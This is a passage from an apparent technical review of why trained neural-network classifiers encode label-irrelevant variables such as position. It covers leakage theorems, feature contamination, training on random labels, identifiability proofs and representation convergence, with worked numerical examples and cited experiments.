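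Even a compressed representation may contain position. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, cite a limit that Achille and Soatto derived. If a variable N is independent of the label, and the representation keeps all the information that the input has about the label, then

I(Z; N) ≤ I(Z; X) − I(X; Y)

With five equally common animal categories, the label accounts for log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. If compression leaves 6 bits in total, up to 3.7 bits could describe position, enough to distinguish about 12 equally likely places. Those bits could instead describe breed or background. Position has to disappear only if compression continues to 2.3 bits. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that even an explicit penalty on total information doesn't control how a network divides the information that remains, and they add a second penalty on information that varies within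 a class.

### Leakage that a useful representation cannot avoid

The arguments so far show that a network may keep unlabelled information, but Stadler and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it must. They assume that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and that no input rules out any label, so P(Y = y | X = x) is above zero for every x and y. The second assumption is reasonable for labels such as "attractive", on which people disagree.

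They measure a representation's usefulness by how much it improves the best possible guess of the label:

utility = log₂ [P(correct label, given Z) / P(correct label, without Z)]

For any other attribute S, they measure leakage by how much the representation improves the best guess for someone who already knows the label:

leakage = log₂ [P(correct S, given Z and Y) / P(correct S, given Y)]

By the theorem, the leakage for the worst attribute is at least as large as the utility. As a corollary, the leakage is zero for every attribute only if the representation is independent of the input, and therefore useless.

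In the first step of the proof, Stadler and colleagues show that the worst leakage is the same whether or not the guesser knows the label, because every label is possible for every input and so learning the label never rules out an input. The second step is that the representation can reveal the label only by revealing something about the input, so its worst leakage about the input must be at least as large as its utility.

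For example, suppose four inputs, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. Let the representation be that probability. A guess of the label is right half the time without the representation, while the best guess with it is right with probability 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the input, which averages 0.75. The utility is log₂ (0.75 / 0.5) = 0.585 bits.

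Now let the attribute S be the identity of the input. If the label is 1, the four inputs have probabilities 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, so the best guess is A, which is right 45% of the time. If the label is 0, the best guess is D, which is also right 45% of the time. The representation has a different value for each input, so a guess based on it is always right. The leakage is log₂ (1 / 0.45) = 1.15 bits, about twice the utility.

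A classifier that only has to name the more likely label could use a simpler representation that records only whether the probability is above one half. The utility is still 0.585 bits, but someone who knows the label and this representation can identify the input 65% of the time, so the leakage about S falls to log₂ (0.65 / 0.45) = 0.53 bits. This can be less than the utility because the theorem guarantees only that some attribute, not necessarily S, leaks that much. To minimise cross-entropy perfectly, however, a network must output the exact probabilities, so it would need to distinguish all four inputs.

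The attribute that leaks can be any property of the input and label, including an artificial one that has no simple description and interests nobody. The theorem also assumes the best possible guesser, so it doesn't show that a linear probe could read the attribute. And it doesn't predict a difference between trained and untrained networks, because a random network that gives every input its own representation leaks at least as much.

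In their face experiments, Stadler and colleagues found that, for every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility. They then trained the networks to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. Its leakage fell, but another attribute's leakage still exceeded the utility. They predicted the attributes with a random forest, which is non-linear, so these results don't show that the attributes are linearly readable either.

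If the input determines the label, the theorem doesn't apply. A representation that contains only that label then has perfect utility and leaks nothing beyond the label. Every animal in the rendered pictures is recognisable, so the theorem doesn't require the animal classifier to encode breed, size or position.

### Variables that directly affect the label

A result by Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, does identify a particular variable that a network must encode. The label is a number,

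y = s + ρn + noise

where s and n are independent, normally distributed variables with a variance of 1, and ρ, which is above zero, sets how strongly n affects the label. (Rajput allows s and n to have several components.) The network learns to minimise the average squared error.

The best prediction is s + ρn. If a network doesn't use n, its best prediction is s, which raises the average squared error by exactly ρ², or 0.09 when ρ is 0.3. Any network that reaches the lowest possible error must therefore encode n, although a real network might not reach that minimum if ρ is small.

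Rajput also shows that if the head can amplify a change in the representation by at most a factor of L, then a small change in n must move the representation by at least ρ/L times as much, on average. With ρ = 0.3 and L = 10, ρ/L is 0.03. Without a limit on L, the encoder could store n in differences too small for a practical probe to detect but that the head could still use to recover it.

The variable has to affect the label directly. If n is correlated with s but adds no information about the label once s is known, the best prediction can be made without n. The exact result also covers only this linear model, and Rajput offers a less precise argument for classifiers.

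For the animal classifier, size would help even when shape is already known if some sheep and cows looked alike except for their size. A classifier that ignored size would then have a higher loss. If shape alone always determines the category, the classifier doesn't need size. Random position never helps predict the category, so the result gives no reason to expect the network to encode it.

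## Second explanation: gradient descent and varied data strengthen the variable

The second explanation, unlike the first, predicts that training makes position easier to read, even though position never helps to predict the category. This could happen because gradient descent also strengthens features that accompany the useful ones, or because training on animals in many positions teaches the network to represent where they are.

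### How feature contamination works

Zhang and colleagues, in *Feature Contamination*, analysed gradient descent in a simple setting where they could follow every step. There are two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a sum of features:

x = Σ y zⱼ mⱼ (core features) + Σ zⱼ mⱼ

Each feature has its own direction mⱼ, perpendicular to all the others, and its amount zⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. The core features change sign with the label, so they are enough to predict it perfectly. The background features have the same distribution in both classes and contain no information about the label.

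The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its output is

h(x) = Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖ · x)

where a positive output means class +1. The weights wₖ start at random values and change during training, while each aₖ keeps a small fixed value, either positive or negative.

When a unit with positive aₖ is active and the network's answer is not yet confident enough, gradient descent adds a small multiple of y x to wₖ. The component of y x along a core direction is y × y zⱼ, which equals zⱼ because y² = 1, so the unit's core weights grow whichever class the input comes from. As they grow, the unit fires more often for class +1, where the core features are positive, and less often for class −1, where they are negative. Units with negative aₖ come to fire for class −1 in the same way. Zhang and colleagues proved that, after enough steps, a substantial share of the units fire for almost every input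 from one class and almost none from the other.

Along a background direction, the update is y zⱼ, so inputs from class +1 push the weight up and inputs from class −1 push it down. These pushes would cancel if the unit fired equally often for both classes, but it no longer does. The average push is roughly

½ (p₊ − p₋) μ

where p₊ and p₋ are the unit's firing rates for the two classes and μ is the average amount of the background feature. With firing rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and an average of 0.5, class +1 pushes the weight up by 0.2375 and class −1 pushes it down by 0.0125. The net push is 0.225, although the feature is useless for predicting the label.

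Suppose a unit in the animal classifier fires for dogs but hardly ever for horses, and most of the photographs contain some grass. Pictures of dogs strengthen the unit's weight on grass, because a more active unit raises the score for "dog". Pictures of horses would weaken that weight if the unit fired for them, but it rarely does.

Units in a linear network are always on, so both firing rates are in effect 1 and the pushes cancel. Zhang and colleagues proved that background weights in such a network stay close to their small starting values.

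The theorem for ReLU networks holds even with weight decay. In simulations, background weights also grew with other activation functions and other versions of gradient descent. The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that units in trained networks responded more selectively to particular classes than units in random networks. They also added red borders, unrelated to the labels, to CIFAR-10 pictures and visualised the features a ResNet learned from them. The colours differed clearly from those of features learned from the original pictures.

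### Why larger weights may not make a variable readable

The push depends on a background feature's average, not on how much the feature varies. A constant input of 0.5 would receive the same push of 0.225, even though a constant contains no information.

If the network receives an animal's horizontal position as a distance from the centre, negative on the left and positive on the right, the average is zero, so the weight on position receives no push. Suppose instead that five features mark five vertical strips of the picture, each equal to 1 when the animal is in its strip and 0 otherwise. Each feature averages 0.2, so its weight receives a push of ½ × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. But all five weights grow by the same amount, so the unit's response increases equally wherever the animal is, and position becomes no easier to read.

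A unit also sums the contributions of the core features and the background. Its activation is 4 whether the core features contribute 3 and the background 1, or each contributes 2. A probe can separate the two contributions only if different units combine them in different proportions. Random weights provide many such combinations, but training may make the units for one class more alike.

Zhang and colleagues studied why networks fail when backgrounds change. In their model, the trained network makes almost no errors on inputs like those it learned from, but performs badly when the background features become negative and switch its units off. They measured weights and errors, not how well a probe could read the background. Their theorem shows that gradient descent can strengthen a network's response to an irrelevant feature, but it doesn't show that the feature becomes easier to read than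 in an untrained network.

They do conjecture that a model trained on a sufficiently diverse dataset keeps features that are uncorrelated with the label and arranges them linearly in its representation. They have only preliminary evidence for this. If it is true, varied data should make such features easier to read with a linear probe.

### Varying what the network does not have to predict

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of varied data in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million pictures, each showing one of 548 objects from 117 categories. They randomized the object's position, distance and rotation and placed it in one of ten indoor or outdoor scenes with varied lighting. They scaled the objects so that their longest sides were the same length.

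The researchers trained separate convolutional networks to predict an object's distance, its horizontal and vertical position, its rotation or its category. Each network received no labels for the other variables. The researchers then made training sets of the same size with less variation. In one, all the objects belonged to the same category. In another, the camera always pointed at the centre of the object, so its position never changed.

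Varying the position could plausibly teach a category network to ignore it, as the traditional view of recognition suggests, and a probe would then read position less well. Or it could lead the network to represent position better, although no label required it.

Xie and colleagues fitted linear readouts to several layers of an 18-layer ResNet, using 2,000 new pictures in which everything varied. Category was easier to read from the intermediate layers of networks trained on distance, position or rotation when the training pictures had included all 117 categories. Likewise, position was easier to read from the intermediate layers of networks trained on distance, rotation or category when position had varied during training.

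The category networks were an exception in their last two layers, where varied positions made the representation more invariant and position harder to read. Average pooling in the second-to-last layer, which replaces each grid of activations with its average, probably explains much of the change. Suppose a feature has a grid of 49 activations, with a 5 where the dog is and zeros everywhere else. A probe can read the dog's position from the location of the 5. After pooling, the feature has a single value of 5/49, or about 0.1, regardless of where the dog is. A network that detects dogs equally well in every part of the picture will therefore encode position clearly just before pooling and lose much of that information just afterwards.

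The experiment is a limited test of the second explanation because its main comparison is between varied and restricted training, not between trained and untrained networks. For category, Xie and colleagues included both comparisons, and networks trained on distance, position or rotation usually did much better than untrained ones. But they did not report an untrained baseline for position in networks trained on category, the case most like the animal classifier.

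The test pictures also differed from those used to train the restricted networks. A network trained only on centred objects may process an object near the edge badly. Part of the advantage of varied training may therefore come from avoiding this failure rather than from improving on what random weights provide.

The unlabelled variable may also have been useful in some of the networks. The engine defined each object's rotation relative to a standard pose, so a network has to recognise an object to some extent before it can work out how the object is turned. Xie and colleagues point this out and add that the connection between category and position is less obvious. Usefulness therefore cannot easily explain why the position networks came to encode category.

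Until the last few layers, networks trained on different variables often had representations about as similar as those of two networks trained on the same variable from different random starts. Xie and colleagues also tested how well a linear model could use the activations of a 50-layer ResNet to predict recordings from four visual areas of monkeys' brains.

| Trained to predict | Number of outputs | Average score for predicting brain activity |
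|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 |
| Position | 2 | 0.405 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 |
| Nothing (random weights) | – | 0.238 |

Training a model to predict only distance, a single number, gave almost the same score as training it on 117 categories. Since the later visual areas encode both category and position, this result fits the idea that training on one variable also develops representations of others. This evidence is indirect because the score doesn't show which variables the predictions depend on.

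### Fifty people or five hundred

Song and Shmatikov proposed a similar role for variety in the training data. They trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on photographs of 500, with the same total number of photographs and the same training settings. During training, the representations of the network trained on 50 people stayed closer to those it had at random initialization than the other network's did.

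They conjecture that a network can find a simple solution when each class contains only a few kinds of example, but needs more general features when the classes are more varied. With 25 men and 25 women, for instance, a network might classify them by a few distinctive hairstyles. With hundreds of each, it would need features that work for many kinds of face, and these could also help tell individuals apart.

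The result is consistent with this idea, but moving further from the starting point isn't the same as encoding identity better. Song and Shmatikov did not compare how well identity could be read from the two classifiers. The task with 50 people may also have been easier, so that the loss fell sooner and left gradient descent with less to change. Identity is also a subclass variable here, so the experiment doesn't test whether more varied positions would have the same effect.

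### When training weakens irrelevant variables

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared trained networks with untrained copies, which Xie and colleagues mostly did not do, and their results point the other way. They created pictures of a single object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently of the label. They then fitted linear probes for all three properties to the upper layers of the trained and untrained networks.

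Much of the information was available before training. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. Another set of pictures showed large letters made up of small copies of a different letter. A probe on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

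Training made the property the network was trained to classify easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The irrelevant properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though accuracy stayed above chance. Both architectures showed this pattern. So a probe that decodes colour from a shape classifier at well above chance may be detecting the colour information that remains after training has removed some of it.

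Training could make a property less readable even when that property predicted the label. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet mainly encoded colour, and shape was less readable from some layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network encoded shape more strongly. In each case, the more strongly encoded property had been easier to read from the untrained network.

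A weak correlation with the label does not guarantee that training will strengthen a variable either. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on one property and varied how often a second property matched it. The second property was generally no easier to read than in an untrained network, and often harder, until the two matched 90% of the time. At that point it became slightly easier to read.

A further experiment used a small network and inputs of 32 binary digits to test the effect of difficulty. The easy variable depended on one half of the digits and could be computed with a weighted sum. The difficult variable depended on the other half and required an exclusive-or, which checks whether two digits differ and cannot be computed with a weighted sum. The researchers kept the difficult variable matching the label 90% of the time and varied how well the easy variable predicted the label.

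The network relied on the easy variable over the difficult one even when the easy one matched the label only 80% of the time. A probe could read the easy variable fairly well even when it was useless, but could read the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear probes did little better. Individual input digits remained readable with about 80% accuracy even when the variable they belonged to was useless. The network kept information about the digits but computed the difficult variable from them only when this helped with the task.

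### Training on random labels

If researchers assign labels to pictures at random, the labels contain no information about the pictures. Any useful features the model learns must then come from gradient descent and the pictures.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks to memorise random labels and then trained them on new pictures. A VGG network that had memorised labels for 20,000 pictures often learned real labels for another 25,000 faster than a network that started from scratch. Training on random labels tends to make weights larger, which can by itself speed up later learning, but the advantage remained after the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size.

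Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of an input picture, or a patch of it, to the weights of a first-layer unit. If patches vary more in brightness from left to right than in some fine checked pattern, the steps will tend to be larger along the left-to-right direction. Random labels make some of these steps positive and others negative, so the weights have no preferred sign, but they spread out more along directions in which the patches vary more.

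Maennel and colleagues proved a version of this for normally distributed inputs with an average of zero. The directions along which the first layer's weights vary independently come to match those of the data. In experiments, as the data's variation along a direction increased, the weights' variation along it first rose and then fell. Unlike the push in feature contamination, this effect depends on how much the inputs vary.

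They then reproduced the benefit without training on random labels. For a network with three convolutional layers, they calculated starting weights from the statistics of the pictures and of each layer's activations. After 100 training steps on real labels, the network classified about 40% of new pictures correctly, compared with 31% when it started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%.

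These results show that gradient descent can tune a network to its data even when the labels are meaningless. But they are about how quickly the network learns later, and don't show whether a probe can read a particular variable. The first layer also processes only small patches of the image, so it can adapt to common edges and colours without encoding where an animal is.

Random labels sometimes slowed later learning instead. The researchers traced this to units in the later layers that had specialised so much in the memorised pictures that they rarely fired for new ones. Widening the network reduced the problem. In the example they describe in detail, final accuracy on new pictures with real labels was also lower after training on random labels, even when learning was faster.

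Training can first strengthen useful information in a network and later weaken it, as experiments with partly random labels show. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained networks after replacing between 20% and 100% of the labels at random, and repeatedly used a probe to test whether the layers distinguished the true classes. The probe did clearly better than chance before training began. With partly random labels, its accuracy usually rose along with the network's own and peaked early. As the networks went on to memorise the wrong labels, their own accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and then levelled off. The partly random labels still contained some information about the true class, so the true class was not a label-independent variable.

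### Newer comparisons with untrained networks

The debate about number-selective units ended without a clear answer on what training adds. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) returned to that question in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They showed networks pictures of up to 30 black and white dots. The two variables were the total number of dots and the proportion that were white.

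By two measures, training AlexNet on ImageNet categories did almost nothing to strengthen its encoding of number. The share of number-selective units fell slightly, from 7.7% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a linear readout that judged which of two pictures had more dots rose from 84.5% with the untrained network to 85.4% with the trained one.

A harder test, in which number and proportion conflicted, gave a different result. For example, four white dots out of six is a higher proportion than five out of ten, but fewer white dots. On this test, a readout for the higher proportion was 49.9% accurate with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% accurate with the trained one. In all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues tested, training increased the angle between the directions that encoded number and proportion, and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations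 of the two.

To test whether overlap mattered, the researchers altered the activations of trained networks without changing the pictures or weights. More overlap made both variables harder to read. Changing the angle had little effect on accuracy, but it changed how much the readout of one variable worsened when they removed the directions encoding the other. Training can therefore disentangle two variables that a probe could already read one at a time, and an ordinary probe score may not show the improvement.

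Cho and colleagues also trained networks without labels on artificial images, ranging from random noise through striped patterns to elaborate computer-generated textures. The networks separated number and proportion better when the images had more structure, which supports the idea that rich data can strengthen variables that no label specifies. But when the researchers shuffled the ImageNet labels among the pictures, the trained network separated the two variables worse than an untrained one. Rich pictures are evidently not enough if the network has to memorise arbitrary labels.

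The score on conflicting pictures can mislead on its own. The network trained on noise scored 72.5% on them, higher than the ImageNet network, but only 52.3% when number and proportion agreed. Over all the pictures, it scored 56.4%, compared with 75.2% for the ImageNet network. The ImageNet experiment also shares a weakness with Hong and colleagues' study of position, since nobody controlled the number of objects in the training photographs. Some categories, such as fruit or birds, may appear in groups more often than others, so number may have helped predict the label.

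*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) provides a counterexample from chemistry. It compares linear probes on a network trained to generate molecules with probes on an untrained network of the same architecture. On 32,054 molecules, the probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. The two scores were within 0.036 of each other for every property tested, and the untrained network did slightly better on molecular size and weight. The paper concludes that the architecture and input format, not training, made these properties readable. The network was not a classifier, but the result shows that training may add little when the input already describes the variable well.

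### Why the results differ

The studies by Xie and colleagues and by Hermann and colleagues used different baselines, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Suppose a probe reads a variable with 60% accuracy from an untrained network, 50% after varied training and 40% after training in which the variable never changed. Varied training has then strengthened the variable relative to restricted training but weakened it relative to random weights. Xie and colleagues' results for position in category networks could have this pattern, but their results for category in the other networks could not, because those networks also beat the untrained baseline.

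The result also depends on which layer is probed. Hermann and Lampinen probed only upper layers, where training on a few classes tends to discard information, as in neural collapse. Xie and colleagues found their improvements in intermediate layers, and in the category networks the improvement in position became a loss near the output. Maennel and colleagues likewise found useful adaptation in early layers and harmful specialisation in later ones. This may explain why shuffled labels were harmful in Cho and colleagues' AlexNet, which they measured at the last convolutional layer. The number of classes may also matter, since the tunnel studies found smaller losses in networks trained on more classes, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks had to distinguish only seven shapes, colours or textures.

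Training can improve a probe's accuracy more when the variable is harder to compute. A probe already reads colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet, so training can only leave its accuracy unchanged or lower it. A linear probe has much more trouble reading an object's category from random features of a cluttered scene, so training has a lot of room to improve its accuracy.

But difficulty alone doesn't make training helpful. In the exclusive-or experiment, computing the hard variable had nothing to do with computing the easy one, so learning the easy one did not help. Locating a dog in front of a forest, however, takes much the same computation as recognising the dog. Training seems most likely to strengthen an unlabelled variable when the variable is hard to read from random features and shares part of its computation with the labelled task. This would also explain why varied positions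 and backgrounds help, since they prevent the network from relying on a few pixels in the middle of the picture. Feature contamination does not explain why variation helps, because its effect doesn't depend on variation.

The animal pictures would allow a cleaner test than any of these studies. Researchers could train one copy of the classifier on animals in random positions and another on centred animals, and leave a third untrained. They would then fit the same linear probe for position to every layer of all three, using animals in random positions. If varied training strengthens position, the probe should be more accurate on the copy trained on random positions than on the untrained one, at least in the layers before pooling. If the probe is equally accurate on those two copies but less accurate on the one trained on centred animals, then restricted training has damaged the representation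 and varied training has only avoided the damage.

Training a fourth copy on random positions with shuffled category labels would help separate the effect of gradient descent on varied pictures from the effect of learning to recognise animals. If position became more readable only with the true labels, the explanation would have to involve what recognition requires.

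## Third explanation: the task requires recovering the underlying variables

A network trained to predict many different labels may do best by recovering the variables those labels depend on. For example, an animal's size, leg length and snout length all help to tell cats, dogs, sheep, cows and horses apart. If the encoder recovers these variables, the head can compute every category from them, and a probe can read them even though the training labels don't include them.

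Identifiability is a guarantee that training recovers the variables behind the data, up to some stated transformation. Reizinger and colleagues proved this for ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

### The theorem and its proof

This explanation assumes that d hidden numbers, called latents, determine each picture. Each category c has a class vector v_c, a typical list of latents for that category. The process that makes the data picks a category, with all categories equally likely, and draws a list of latents z near its class vector. It then turns z into a picture x, and different latents always produce different pictures. Both z and v_c have length one, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. The probability of drawing z is proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tightly the latents cluster around the class vector.

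By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture with latents z belongs to category c is

P(c | z) = exp(κ v_c · z) / Σₖ exp(κ vₖ · z)

A classifier's output has the same form, with the head's weights w_c in place of κ v_c and the representation h(x) in place of z. Cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones. If we divide the probability of category a by that of category b and take the logarithm, the match requires

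(wₐ − w_b) · h(x) = κ (vₐ − v_b) · z

The left side is a weighted sum of activations and the right side is a weighted sum of latents. With at least d + 1 categories, and class vectors that differ in all d directions, we have d independent equations and can solve them for z. Each latent is then a weighted sum of activations, which is what a linear probe computes. The animal pictures have five categories, which give only four independent equations, so the theorem could cover at most four of their latents.

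The theorem also covers differences within a category. If a large dog is slightly more like a sheep than a small dog is, the correct probability of "dog" might be 0.95 for the large dog and 0.98 for the small one. A network can lower its cross-entropy loss by distinguishing the two.

This argument works only if the label is somewhat uncertain. In the animal pictures every animal is recognisable, so the correct probability is 1 for both dogs, and the network can treat them alike. Training may then lead to neural collapse, which removes the differences that a perfect classifier would keep under the theorem. The theorem also applies to a network that has reached the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution of pictures, not just on a finite training set.

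### Variables whose average never changes

If one latent is horizontal position and its average is the same in every category, all the class vectors have a 0 for it. The difference vₐ − v_b also has a 0 for it, so position drops out of every equation. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the random positions in the animal pictures, however widely they vary.

The class vectors have to vary in enough independent ways to separate all the latents. If average size and average leg length rose in fixed proportion from cats to horses, the equations would determine only one combination of the two, even though both averages would differ between categories.

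A variable can also help predict the category even if its average is the same in every category. If horses always stood in the middle of the frame and cats could be anywhere, an animal's distance from the centre would help the network tell them apart, but which side it was on would not. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes the latents are equally spread out in every category.

For a subclass variable such as breed, the guarantee depends on how the breeds differ. Terriers and greyhounds differ in size and leg length, which also differ between categories, so a network that recovered those variables would separate the two breeds. The theorem does not guarantee this for two breeds that differ only in coat pattern, if every pattern is equally common in all five categories.

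### Tests on artificial data and images

Reizinger and colleagues first generated data that followed their assumptions. They trained a small network to predict the class, then fitted a linear model to predict the latents from the network's representation. The standard setting had 5 latents, 100 classes and a κ of 10, and they varied one part of it at a time.

| Change from the standard setting | R² for the latents |
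|---|---|
| None | 0.998 |
| 10 latents | 0.972 |
| 20 latents | 0.821 |
| 10 classes | 0.975 |
| 10,000 classes | 0.998 |
| Tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 0.655 |
| Different distribution (Laplace) around the class vectors | 0.854 |

The score fell most when the clusters were tight. Tight clusters hardly overlap, so a network can get close to the lowest loss using only coarse information about the latents, which leaves little for gradient descent to correct. The animal pictures have the same problem. Randomly replacing up to 80% of the labels did little harm, presumably because the remaining labels still depended on the latents. In a related task, where the network had to identify individual samples, 10 clusters were too few to recover 10 or 20 latents, which is consistent with the theorem.

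They then trained networks to classify images by category on several standard datasets and predicted other variables from the networks' representations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for some of these variables, first for a linear model on the pixels and then for one on the representation of an 18-layer ResNet.

| Images | Variable | From pixels | From the trained network |
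|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Rendered solids (Shapes 3D) | Size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Objects on a robot arm (MPI 3D) | Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Photographs of toys (smallNORB) | Camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Reizinger and colleagues present these results as support for the theorem, but they are better evidence for a different explanation. The designers of these collections combined every category with every position, size or viewpoint, so these variables are independent of the label and their averages don't differ between categories. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the network to encode them. The experiment also lacks an untrained network for comparison, and random convolutional filters might account for much of the improvement over the pixels.

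Reizinger and colleagues also tested two networks trained on ImageNet, this time including untrained networks for comparison. They used linear classifiers to predict properties that human annotators had noted about each picture, such as whether it was unusually dark. The classifiers predicted most of these properties significantly better than chance, but some, including brightness, could also be predicted from the untrained networks or the pixels. The significance tests compared accuracy with 50%, not with the untrained networks' accuracy, so a significant result may not reflect anything the networks learned in training. In ordinary photographs, these properties may also be related to the category.

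### How many tasks determine how many variables

If recovering the variables is a response to having many labels, a network with too few labels should fail to recover them. Johnston and Fusi (2023) tested this in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* by varying the number of tasks. They used one network to mix five latent variables into a tangled input that varied in nearly 200 dimensions, then trained a second network on this input to perform several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of latent variables in two with a randomly placed flat boundary.

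Their main test was stricter than an ordinary probe. They fitted a linear readout on one half of the latent space and tested it on the other. For example, they might fit a readout for size to animals on the left and test it on animals on the right. A readout of the tangled input worked well on the half used for fitting but much worse on the other half.

After training on a single task, the second network's representation had collapsed to roughly one dimension, which encoded little besides the answer to that task. The other latents appeared when the network was trained on more tasks. The readouts passed 90% accuracy on new yes-or-no tasks once the network had learned eight tasks, and they predicted the latents' exact values with an r² above 0.8 once it had learned nine.

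An example with two latents helps explain why the number of tasks matters. Suppose a network receives one noisy measurement of an animal's size and leg length, each relative to the average, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The network gives a probability of 0.69 that the animal is larger than average. If the noise is normally distributed, this means the estimated size is half a standard deviation above average, or 0.1. That answer leaves the leg length unknown, so on a graph with size on the horizontal axis and leg length on the vertical axis, the animal could be anywhere along a vertical line.

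Now suppose the network must also classify whether size plus leg length is above zero, and it assigns "yes" a probability of 0.92. The boundary for this question is a diagonal line, and the estimate lies 1.41 standard deviations, or 0.28, beyond it. The only point on the vertical line that far beyond the diagonal has a leg length of 0.3, so two boundaries in different directions determine both coordinates. If the second question had instead been whether size is above 0.2, the probability would have been 0.31, which again implies a size of 0.1 but leaves leg length undetermined.

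Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a general version of this for networks that receive a series of noisy measurements. If the network gives the correct probability p for a task after t measurements, then

distance from the task's boundary = (σ / √t) Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With at least as many tasks as latents, and boundaries that face in enough different directions, these distances determine the best estimate of every latent. A linear probe can read the estimate approximately, because the function that usually converts a network's scores into probabilities has nearly the same shape as Φ.

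The proof depends on noise. Without it, a perfect network would answer every question with a probability of 0 or 1, which reveals only which side of the boundary an input is on, not how far it is from the boundary. In the paper's experiments, recurrent networks trained without noise didn't form the same map of the two latents. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem also requires uncertainty, which limits how far it applies to easily recognisable animals.

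Vafidis and colleagues tested recurrent networks on two latents by fitting a linear readout to three quadrants of the latent space and scoring it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, close to the limit of about 0.976 that measurement noise sets for any network. With more latents, readouts did badly when there were fewer tasks than latents. Transformers recovered the latents almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as latents, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. Strong correlations between the latents during training did little harm. The networks could separate two latents with a correlation of 0.97, but failed when the correlation was perfect.

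These results agree with the count from the classification theorem, where a five-category classifier provides four independent equations that act like four tasks. Such a classifier also makes all its decisions from one representation. When Vafidis and colleagues instead trained a network on two tasks, with a cue indicating which one to perform, the network used a separate part of its representation for each task, and the two latents could not be decoded.

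The tasks also have to depend on the latents in a fairly simple way. Johnston and Fusi divided the latent space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to "yes" or "no". Networks trained on 15 of these grid tasks did not recover the latents in a form that generalised, but networks trained on 45 grid tasks and 15 tasks with flat boundaries did. Real categories probably lie somewhere in between. Whether an animal is a horse depends on its size and shape in a fairly regular way, but a category such as "pet" might include both a goldfish and a pony.

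Johnston and Fusi predict that if an animal's tasks depend on three of five variables, its brain activity will still encode the other two, but not in the linear form that generalises. This prediction could also apply to classifiers, and another of their experiments is consistent with it. They showed pictures of chairs and flat shapes to a network trained on ImageNet and tried to read variables such as position and size. Readouts fitted to one half of the range generalised poorly to the other half until the researchers trained additional layers on tasks that depended on these variables. An ordinary probe, fitted and tested on the full range, can miss this difference.

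The number of tasks can't explain everything, however. Xie and colleagues' networks learned only to predict the two numbers that give an object's position, but they still encoded its category.

### Convergence between networks

If many tasks leave only one good way to represent the world, different networks should arrive at similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening. The paper argues that each additional task rules out some representations, that larger networks should come closer to the best one, and that a general bias towards simple solutions should make those networks agree.

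"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks by listing each picture's nearest neighbours in each network's representation and measuring how much the lists overlapped. Networks that transferred well to a range of tasks agreed with one another more than weaker ones did. The paper also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means the two networks shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. With 1,024 pairs to draw from, chance would give about 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance but far from a common representation.

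We can infer little about a narrow classifier from this evidence. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, and note that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts. In their data, networks trained to match pictures with text had representations less similar to those of language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet categories. Similarity between networks' representations also doesn't show which variables they encode. If two animal classifiers grouped pictures only by category, each picture would have similar neighbours in both networks, even though both might have lost information about position.

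Critics have questioned how much of the convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with the number of activations, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions many times and found the score τ that shuffled pairs rarely exceed. They then calculated

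calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

and counted negative results as zero. If the observed score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

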